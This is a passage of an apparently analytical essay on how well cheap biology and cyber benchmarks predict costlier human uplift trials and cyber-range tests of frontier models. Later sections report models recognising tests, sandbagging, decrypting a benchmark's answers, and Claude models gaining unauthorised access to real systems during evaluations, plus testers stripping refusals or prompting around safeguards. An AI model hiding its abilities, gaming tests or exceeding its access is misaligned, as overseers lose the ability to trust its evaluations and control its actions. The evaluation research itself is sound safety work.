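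Other human assessments of Mythos 5 were less impressive. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, worked on catastrophic scenarios and reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. But every plan had critical gaps. Chemistry red-teamers rated the model higher than the biologists did, at or near the level of a specialist. Anthropic reports that in a chemistry trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet, but it gives no figures.

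Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the higher threshold but hadn't crossed it, mainly because the model rarely produced genuinely new approaches and tended to go along with a flawed plan, sometimes after noticing the flaw. Anthropic added that AI usually does worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best from the model still takes expertise in both science and AI. These reasons are sensible, but they come almost entirely from people's impressions, and no automated score in the card directly measures either of the two main weaknesses.

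### Skipping the human tests for Opus 4.8

Anthropic ran no red-teaming or uplift trials on Claude Opus 4.8, which it released in May 2026, between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. It argued that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview, which had undergone human assessments and stayed below the higher threshold. Anthropic therefore used an earlier model's performance, rather than a fixed score, as the cut-off for deciding whether to run human assessments.

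The automated results mostly support the argument. Opus 4.8 did worse than Mythos Preview on seven of nine general life-science tests, tied on one and did better on one. It also scored much lower on VCT, at 0.470.

One result counted against skipping the human tests. On the test of designing DNA fragments that pass suppliers' safety checks, the automated marker gave Opus 4.8 credit for seven of ten targets and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview took a reasonable approach and that the marker wrongly penalised it. Anthropic may well be right, but it discounted the result, and no human test followed that could have shown whether this was a mistake.

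Ranking models by automated tests is probably safe when the gap is as large as the one between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, but it could fail in a case like Mythos 5. If Anthropic had compared Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview only on VCT and the long-form tasks, it would have found no improvement and could have skipped the assessments in which experts rated Mythos 5 higher. Anthropic uses a wider set of tests than that, so this mistake is less likely. In July 2026, Anthropic made a similar comparison for Claude Opus 5 and judged that it posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5.

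Testing Opus 4.8 in the protocol trial would also be unusually informative, because the model is newer than Opus 4.5, 4.6 and Mythos Preview but has a lower VCT score than any of them. Its users should make about as many critical errors as Opus 4.5's users did if VCT predicts trial results well, and far fewer if newer models simply help more. A trial with a dozen people per group might distinguish these predictions, provided the gap is as large as the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

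### Beam and Kimi K3

Other developers have published fewer results that fit this comparison. Amazon's 2025 evaluation of Nova Premier included expert red-teaming and uplift studies, which could reveal a false negative because the model stayed below the company's thresholds. The clearest recent example outside Anthropic comes from Reflection, which releases its models' weights for anyone to download.

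Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares its model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. Both went through automated biology tests and a small trial with novices:

| Test | Beam | Kimi K3 | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text-only questions | 52.0% | 50.5% | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 60.0% | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% |
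| World Class Biology | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% |
| ABC-Bench, screening evasion | 27.9% | 46.2% | – |
| **Trial, mean score** | **0.4** | **6.6** | – |

(The VCT figures come from a newer, text-only set of questions, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's.)

The trial had 20 participants without a scientific education, ten for each model. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, with only their assigned model for help. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

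Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without those points, the group's mean would have been about 1.0 instead of 6.6. Reflection says the difference between the groups isn't statistically significant and is only a slight sign that Beam is safer.

Kimi K3 came out ahead in the trial, as it had by a clear margin on three of the tests, while Beam was slightly ahead on the two tests of virology and pathogens. Because one participant decided the trial's result, this pattern does not show that general biology tests predict uplift better than virology tests do.

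Beam also refused more requests on a benchmark of high-risk biology requests (64.6%) than Kimi K3 did (at most 35.9%). If refusals stopped some people in the Beam group, the trial partly measured Beam's safety training rather than its knowledge. This distinction matters a lot for an open model because users can often train the refusals away. Reflection does not report how many refusals occurred during the trial.

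Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure uplift in the usual sense. It does suggest that most people with no scientific background can't produce a usable plan in five hours, even with models that beat experts on all four knowledge tests. This result is closer to those of the laboratory trials than to that of the desk trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, perhaps because Reflection's novices had to organise a whole project rather than relay well-defined questions to a model.

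The rare high score deserves more attention than the medians of zero, because even one novice in ten getting much further than the rest with a given model could matter more than the average. A group of ten will often include no such person, and finding none among Beam's ten users is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which means no material increase in risk over open models that people can already download. Anthropic instead compares its models with the tools available in 2023. Under Reflection's definition, Beam could help people considerably more than a search engine does and still be rated "Limited", provided the open model Kimi K3 helps them as much.

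### Small samples and moving thresholds

Differences like this make it hard to pool developers' results. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. They tried to derive a common numerical threshold for biology but found the public evidence too limited to support one.

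Anthropic's definitions have also shifted. In April 2026, the higher threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons capable of far more harm than past catastrophes. Anthropic admitted in the Mythos Preview card that, read literally, this already applied to many models, because they made such teams more productive. By the time of Opus 4.8, a model had to be able to replace the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to novel weapons. Anthropic calls this a clarification and believes its earlier decisions would stand under either wording. The new wording is probably closer to what people fear, but the meaning of "dangerous" changed during the period the table covers, which makes it harder to say which models a benchmark should have identified as dangerous.

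The automated scores and human results don't always come from the same version of a model. For Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the highest automated score from several versions made during training, while the human trials used one earlier version. Anthropic chose that version partly based on its automated scores and argues that the differences were small. For Mythos 5, Anthropic expected the tested version and the final model to be broadly similar but didn't compare them directly.

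The developer also designs or commissions most of these assessments, sets the thresholds and interprets the results. Outside experts do much of the grading, and a second internal team reviewed the evidence for Opus 4.5, but Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its scaling policy made the final decision on that model. People with a commercial interest in the answer therefore judge borderline results, such as an uplift of 1.97 against a threshold of 2. This doesn't imply bad faith, and Anthropic does publish unfavourable evidence, such as the exercise with the generalist biologists.

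These concerns arose together in the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic again placed above the lower threshold and below the higher one. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* agrees that this is probably right, but objects that the tests for the higher threshold have become "largely vibe checks" because the formal tests are saturated.

An outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 also agreed with the decision but criticised the basis for it. The reviewers said the expert assessments may have involved fewer than ten people, with only three judging chemical weapons. They also suspected that one automated test, the RNA task, gave the model too little compute. Human participants had two or three hours, which the reviewers estimated was equivalent to two to ten times the resources the model received. If they are right, the score understates the model's ability,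 and earlier scores on the same task may do so too.

The reviewers' main complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outside testers a version of the model to examine for other risks. They asked for more experts and for new automated tests of the steps at which attempts to make weapons fail. At a minimum, they wanted an outside assessor to see all the unpublished data behind such a decision, ask Anthropic follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. SecureBio has done something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports. Access to the individual scores would be especially valuable with groups this small, because an assessor could then calculate the missing confidence intervals.

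## From knowledge questions to simulated networks to real systems

Cyber is a better field than biology for checking whether simple tests predict the results of more laborious ones, because most of the laborious tests in cyber don't need human participants. Evaluators can test the same model on knowledge questions, capture-the-flag tasks, a simulated company network and, with the owner's permission, a real network. Each takes more work to set up than the last and more closely resembles a real attack.

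Scores usually fall as tests get more realistic. A developer can lower the cut-off to allow for this, but a screening test must still rank models in roughly the same order as the more realistic one. Ideally, it also shows how far apart the models are.

### Knowing a technique and applying it

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTFKnow, a set of 3,992 questions built from published accounts of how people solved past challenges. It consists of 1,996 items about what would work in a described situation, each included once as a multiple-choice question and once without the options.

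| | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2% | 35.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79.2% | 30.4% |
| Five student competitors (on a sample) | 63.3% | 32.7% |

Random guessing doesn't explain the drop. If a model scored 86.5% on four-option questions by guessing whenever it didn't know the answer, it would still have known about 82% of the answers.

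The models rank in nearly the same order in each column, but the gaps between their scores change a lot. Llama 3 looks as good as GPT-4 Turbo and clearly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on multiple choice, but on open answers it is 15 points behind GPT-4 Turbo and barely ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Solving a challenge is harder still. Ji and colleagues say that models in earlier studies solved no more than 30% of real challenges, even among the simpler ones, although the baseline agent in their own comparison solved 39 out of 100 on one set. Many failures had little to do with security. Agents lacked a software library, couldn't install it, or couldn't debug a script that was nearly right. When the team gave the agent better tools and a searchable store of techniques, it solved 73 of the same 100. So part of the gap between what models knew and what they could do came from the test set-up.

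Those models are now very old, but *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop on a newer set of tests. Models scored about 70% on security knowledge but 20% to 40% in contests where an agent has to attack other systems while defending its own. These percentages have no common scale, though. They show that the contests are harder, but not that knowledge scores rank models badly.

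Knowledge questions are probably close to useless as a cyber screen for current models. A freely downloadable model from 2024 got 87% of the CTFKnow multiple-choice questions right, which leaves little room to distinguish it from stronger models.

### From single tasks to a 32-step attack

AISI's main cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 and never finished.

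Later counts differ, mainly because AISI tested a second version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished the first range in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. For GPT-5.5, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported two completions in ten, but AISI's later post gives three, without explaining the change. Comparing six completions for Mythos Preview with two for GPT-5.5 therefore mixes later and earlier results.

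Even six successes against three is weak evidence that one model is better. If two equally good models each made ten attempts, a given one would lead the other by three or more successes about 13% of the time.

Newer models have little room left to improve on this range. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an AISI chart on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and both came close to completing the whole attack. AISI published the chart in summer 2026, only a few months after a model first completed the attack.

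Two open-weight models provide the best comparison between single tasks and the range. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 single tasks, both overall and at each of the four difficulty levels. On the range, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the single tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. Anyone predicting range performance from the task scores alone would have overestimated both models.

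For a screen, a false positive is the safer mistake. A cut-off at Opus 4.6's single-task score would have flagged GLM-5.2, and testing on the range would then have shown that it was somewhat weaker than Opus 4.6. A false negative would be a model that does badly on single tasks but well on the range. AISI's published results contain no clear example.

AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence than the task scores because the comparison covers only a few ranges. AISI also made no special effort to adapt its set-up to the open models. If a poorly adapted set-up lowers performance more in a long attack than on a short task, that could explain part of the pattern.

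Computing costs are a weak reason to stop at the single tasks. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so ten runs with Opus 4.6 cost less than $1,000. The range is expensive mainly because experts have to build it and replace it once models begin to complete it.

### How small differences grow

Models with similar task scores can have different completion rates on a cyber range because the chance of failure accumulates over many steps. Suppose a model completes each step with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attack. It then completes all 32 steps with probability *p*³². A model that is 98% reliable at each step finishes 52% of the time, while one that is 96% reliable finishes 27% of the time.

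That difference would be hard to detect with single tasks. By the standard formula, an evaluator would need more than 1,100 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of telling 98% from 96%. AISI's comparison used five attempts at each of 70 tasks, or 350 in total, and repeated attempts at the same task provide less information than attempts at new ones.

The arithmetic is only a rough guide, since agents can often retry and some steps are much harder than others. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. That looks more like one serious obstacle than chance failures spread evenly across the steps, although AISI can't tell whether the model lacked a particular skill or lost track of its plan. If it was one obstacle, the two models might have scored the same on a range with a different eleventh step, and an evaluator with only two or three ranges can't rule this out.

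The attacker also starts inside the range's network, which nobody defends. Anterola and colleagues use Folkerts and colleagues' 2026 results on this range as a proxy for attack capability, but caution that these results aren't direct estimates of how often real cybercrime would succeed.

### Networks with decoys and some defences

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ABC-Bench, built a larger and messier set of networks for *AgentCyberRange*. In one part, agents look for flaws in 15 real web applications. In the other, they start from a single entry point and try to take over as many machines as possible across eight simulated company networks. Of the 156 machines in these networks, 113 are decoys that play no part in the intended attack. Some networks also have antivirus software or a simulated defender.

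The web part is the cheaper of the two. GPT-5.5 spent about 28 minutes on each web application and 85 minutes on each network.

| Model | Web flaws found, average of three attempts | Network targets taken, average of three attempts | Network targets taken, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 15.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
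| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% | 9.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 17.1% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

On the averages, the cheap part ranks the models exactly as the expensive part does, apart from one tie. But it badly understates GPT-5.5's lead, which is 1.5 points over Opus 4.7 on web applications and nearly 17 on networks. (Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 runs, and the team left those out.)

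The last column shows that the ranking is fragile. On a single attempt, Opus 4.7 falls from second to joint fourth and GLM-5.1 rises from fifth to third. An evaluator who ran each network once could easily conclude that the web test was a poor predictor, even though most of the disagreement came from noise in the network test.

Agents wasted much of their effort on decoy machines with no weakness and missed useful information on machines they had already taken over. They adapted quickly when antivirus software blocked them, but they repeatedly set off traps meant to detect intruders. A capture-the-flag task hardly tests any of this, because it gives the model a system that has a flaw.

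Finding the flaw was often the hardest part on the web applications too. When Liu, Dai and colleagues told the agents which pages were vulnerable, success rates rose by up to 22 percentage points.

### Professionals and agents on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professional testers and several AI agents search for flaws in a university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Nobody had planted flaws or knew in advance how many there were. The team also built ARTEMIS, an agent program that splits the work among many copies of a model and checks findings before submitting them.

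The researchers scored each valid finding for technical difficulty and severity. One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. For three set-ups, there is also a score on Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag tasks:

| Agent program and model | Cybench | Score on the live network | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | 6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | 4 |
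| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | 4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | – | 95.2 | 9 |

The systems in the first two rows use the same model, and their Cybench scores differ by what looks like a single task. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high as the other system. Lin and colleagues think this is because ARTEMIS adds planning and the ability to work for longer, which matter little on short tasks, rather than knowledge. The gap depends heavily on how they scored the findings, though. ARTEMIS had only six valid findings, compared with four for the other system.

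The comparison between models is more worrying for using benchmarks as a screen. With the same agent program, GPT-5 beat Sonnet 4 on Cybench by about 11 points but did no better on the live network. The best version of ARTEMIS used Sonnet 4 for most of the hands-on work and a mixture of other models to supervise. Lin and colleagues attribute its lead over the GPT-5 version to stronger models, but Cybench scores would suggest that Sonnet 4 is weaker than GPT-5.

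A developer who had cleared Sonnet 4 because it scored only 35% on Cybench might therefore have missed a model that could help an agent outperform most professionals. This is one of the closest cases to a false negative in the cyber literature. But each set-up had only one run, and the supervising models, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, must have contributed to the agent's performance.

ARTEMIS with GPT-5 missed some flaws that the professionals found. When the researchers gave the agent hints of varying detail about four of these, it found each at least once. It seems to have been able to exploit flaws that it didn't look for on its own, much like the agents in AgentCyberRange.

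It also had trouble judging whether it had succeeded. Only 55% of its submissions were valid, compared with 100% for most of the professionals. In one case, it treated a redirect back to a login page as proof that it had logged in. A capture-the-flag task removes this problem because finding the hidden string confirms success.

The professionals are also an imperfect standard. Their scores ranged from 25 to 111. Most found the same two flaws, but typically only one or two people found each of the others. None of the professionals managed to exploit one old server, because their browsers would not load its page, but both versions of ARTEMIS exploited it.

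The test had no real defenders, because the university's IT staff knew about it and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Participants could actively work for up to ten hours, while most professional tests last one or two weeks. More time might have favoured the people, who were more likely to build on an initial success, or the agent, which can run all night.

### AISI attacks its own cloud

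AISI has also tested models on a copy of its own research platform, with the same monitoring as the live version but no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't see. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, one model found a five-step way to do this. The model usage cost less than £150. AISI's engineers hadn't known about the problem and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

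This is encouraging evidence for ranges as a predictor, since the most capable models were the ones that linked several weaknesses together, a skill AISI compares to what its ranges test. But AISI doesn't publish results by model, so outsiders can't check whether models ranked in the same order on the range and the platform.

Human judgement was a large part of the effort. When models only read the source code, they produced the most reports of serious flaws, but an experienced engineer found that many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, so an automated count of "critical" findings would have been very misleading. This method was the easiest to set up but took the most human time.

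The exercise also tested detection, which the published ranges leave out. A basic commercial alert system detected nothing, while a more advanced one flagged some of the agents' more aggressive behaviour. AISI doesn't describe anyone trying to stop the agents after an alert, so the exercise can't show whether the agents would have got through a defended network.

### When the lower test is full

The security company Irregular tested two OpenAI models on three increasingly realistic sets of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

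| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and devices | 15% (34 of 226) | 38% (86 of 226) |

Astra scores higher than Sol on every row, so the inexpensive tests rank the two models correctly. But on the first two rows, Sol was already within 15 points of the maximum and Astra reached it, so those scores don't show how much better Astra is.

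AISI has nearly reached this point too. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest single tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five, even though AISI deliberately set a low limit on computing.

Some tests have the opposite problem and are too hard to separate models. Neither OpenAI model solved any of Irregular's hardest challenges, and no model before Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, which is a good reason to count steps as well as completions. Researchers can measure how well one test predicts another only while models get different scores on both. In cyber, that period may last just a few months.

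Some scores near the maximum also exaggerate what a model can do on unfamiliar systems. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's figures, reports that Astra's score fell from 100% on an exploit benchmark to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and concluded that capture-the-flag tests tend to overestimate real-world ability. One benchmark it covered had 71 detected cases of memorisation, and success fell by 29% after the benchmark's makers removed them. Models with different training data have probably memorised different tasks, so memorisation may also distort how models rank against each other.

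Tests on real systems avoid most of these problems. Irregular planted no flaws, and Astra found several previously unknown ones that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database. However, Astra's attack on a browser worked with an important protective layer switched off, so it would not have been enough against an ordinary user. Irregular also predicted the difficulty of its challenges poorly for Sol, which solved 14% of those labelled easy and 17% of those labelled hard.

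Evidence at this level also includes expert opinion. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that internal evaluations and expert assessments together led it to conclude that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Because this was a combined judgement, it doesn't show whether the expert assessments alone would have led to the same conclusion as the automated tests.

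When it released Astra, OpenAI said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both can be true if "well-protected" is a lower standard than "fully hardened", but the difference matters to a hospital or power company assessing whether its own systems are safe.

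The evasion score may be the most useful result from the cheap tests, because it still has room to rise and evasion matters against real defenders. Sol and Astra had the same evasion score, but Astra's success on real systems was more than double Sol's. Evasion might be irrelevant to most of Irregular's real-system challenges, or it might be what limits Astra's success on the hardest ones. Running both models against the same network with active defenders would help distinguish these explanations.

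## How much a cheap test run understates a model

The two agent programs that ran GPT-5 on the live university network got very different scores. Benchmark scores also depend on the tester's choices. Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, tools, computing budget and further training to bring out what a model can do. With too little elicitation, a model may score below the cut-off when it would have passed with more.

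### Computing budget

AISI's standard cyber tests allow a model 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that the tests understate what models can do, both because of the limit and because they use a simple agent program.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take an expert about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in AISI's set was only 12 hours as of May 2026. On the cyber range The Last Ones, no model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

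AISI's earlier study with Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when given 50 million tokens rather than 10 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If that pattern continued, another gain as large as the one from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would require a budget of 1 billion.

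A summary of the Lyptus study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, reports a similar jump for GPT-5.3 Codex. The length of task it could complete in 50% of attempts rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. But rerunning only the failures also gave the model a second attempt at those tasks and meant its score couldn't fall, so the larger token budget probably explains only part of the gain.

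Outside cyber, the gains from larger compute budgets vary much more. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks with budgets well above usual. They also measured the gain from letting a model submit more than one answer, and from splitting the same budget into ten short attempts instead of one long one.

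| Benchmark | Usual and larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions | Gain from ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
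| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

(Gains are in percentage points, or benchmark points for HealthBench's budget gain. They overlap, so they can't be added together. The ± figures are best read as standard deviations across models.)

The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual token budgets were already large. When AISI started from a smaller budget of one million tokens, raising it to 10 million improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%.

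None of these benchmarks tests dangerous biology, and a larger budget affected scores very differently on the two closest to it, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. If so, a small budget should lower scores less on biology questions than on cyber tasks, but it could still lower them a lot on agentic biology tasks like those in ABC-Bench.

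### Repeated attempts and better tools

McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. This is realistic for many cyber attacks, since the attacker can see whether an exploit worked, but someone with ten different answers to a biology question may not know which to believe. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 points without it. Even the 9.3-point gain assumes someone can pick out the right answer afterwards.

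Better tools have produced both very large and very small gains. In the CTFKnow study, they nearly doubled the number of challenges an agent solved. OpenAI found much less room for improvement in its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The model could browse the web during cyber challenges, but it didn't try to in 74% of attempts, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%. Having the model propose several next steps and choose the best one also helped very little.

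One likely reason is that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools, so it needed less help from the agent program. Its remaining failures were mostly general ones, like wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early.

### OpenAI's worst-case training

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so a test of the released version may be a poor measure of what a well-funded attacker could get from it. Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate this by retraining gpt-oss, making one version for biology and another for cyber. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

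The largest reported change came on a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the retrained one scored above the expert baseline of 20%. Evaluators using that baseline as a cut-off would therefore have flagged only the retrained model. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web browsing.

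Despite the extra effort, the retrained model still scored below the expert baseline of 54% on another biology test, which involved finding errors in published laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it also missed the 36.4% threshold on a newer troubleshooting test, whose protocols don't appear online. Low scores like these are much more reassuring when testers have made a serious attempt to raise them.

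In cyber, retraining improved the score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and none of the additional methods added more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching downloaded code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

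OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model was below its High threshold in both fields. SecureBio, whose assessment included manual red-teaming as well as automated tests, ranked the retrained biology model below o3 overall. The comparison with other open models is less reliable because Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain those, so some of gpt-oss's advantage may reflect the greater effort OpenAI put into its own model.

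### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

If a benchmark gives no credit for a refusal, its score mixes ability with willingness to answer:

score = share of questions answered × accuracy on those questions

If refusals are marked wrong, a model that refuses 30% of questions and gets 60% of the rest right will score 42%. Leaving out the refused questions would raise the score to 60%, but that could also misstate the model's ability, because models tend to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and these may be harder or easier than the rest.

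Developers can keep refusals from lowering a model's score by testing a helpful-only version. Wallace and colleagues made one from gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. For competing open models, OpenAI used prompts designed to get around their safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some cyber tasks, but AISI found that a few repeated attempts were enough to get it to comply. These methods may not remove refusals equally well, so a comparison between models can still be unfair.

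Testing without safeguards is standard in cyber, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), but it requires good containment. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations because a misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet.

### Gains that change which models pass

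Suppose thorough testing adds 12 points to every model's score. A developer with a fixed cut-off of 50% can correct for this by lowering the cut-off to 38% for cheap runs. A developer that compares each new model with an earlier one, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8, needs no correction if it tests both models on the same budget.

In some of AISI's results, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the same closed models at 50 million tokens as at 2.5 million, so the shorter runs were good enough for that comparison.

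Unequal gains are harder to correct for because they can change how the models rank. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually benefit more from a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. In AISI's cyber tests of models from the past year, the upward trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. Low-budget runs therefore understate the newest models most, and evaluators most need to screen those models.

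By contrast, splitting the budget into parallel attempts helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks, perhaps because the newer models already solve more tasks in one long run. An evaluator who uses many short attempts instead of a large budget could underestimate the difference between an old model and a new one.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also score low because it recognises a test and changes its behaviour, or because it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). Extra computing won't reveal an ability that a model is hiding. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of december 2025* warns that sandbagging could let a dangerous model reach the public without adequate oversight. In December 2025, AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

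AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the latest published rate of suspicion, finding that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. But considering the possibility doesn't mean the model believed it, and alignment evaluations test how a model chooses to behave rather than how much biology or hacking it knows. A model that knows it is being tested can also still do its best. We therefore can't infer from the 96% figure how many points, if any, the model would lose on a capability benchmark.

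A low rate wouldn't be reassuring either, because models don't always say when they suspect a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The model's predecessor identified 72% and disclosed its awareness in 11%, so anyone judging by disclosure alone would have wrongly concluded that the older model was better at recognising tests.

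Anthropic has also used tools that read a model's internal states to look for suspicion that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from a behavioural audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures are closer to what evaluators need, but cheema rightly objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

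Knowing that it is being tested could raise or lower a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers, which would raise a score. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success on safety tests, but telling it what the test was for did. A wrong description of the test's purpose lowered its success.

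A biology score may understate a model's ability if the model responds to a test of knowledge as if it were a test of whether it will refuse, and withholds answers it could give. Evaluators could check for this by running the same questions with and without a clear statement of the test's purpose, ideally on a helpful-only version of the model.

### Setting a safety margin

In a hypothetical example, a developer sends any model that scores at least 50% on a benchmark to a human trial, and a new model scores 42% in a low-budget run. McFadyen and colleagues reported that a larger budget raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 11.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10.4. If the new model's gain follows a normal distribution with those values, its expected score with a larger budget is about 54%, and it has about a 65% chance of reaching 50%. A developer who relied on the low-budget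 run would skip the human trial for a model that would probably qualify with a larger budget.

The developer can allow for this by lowering the cut-off for cheap runs:

margin = average gain + *z* × standard deviation

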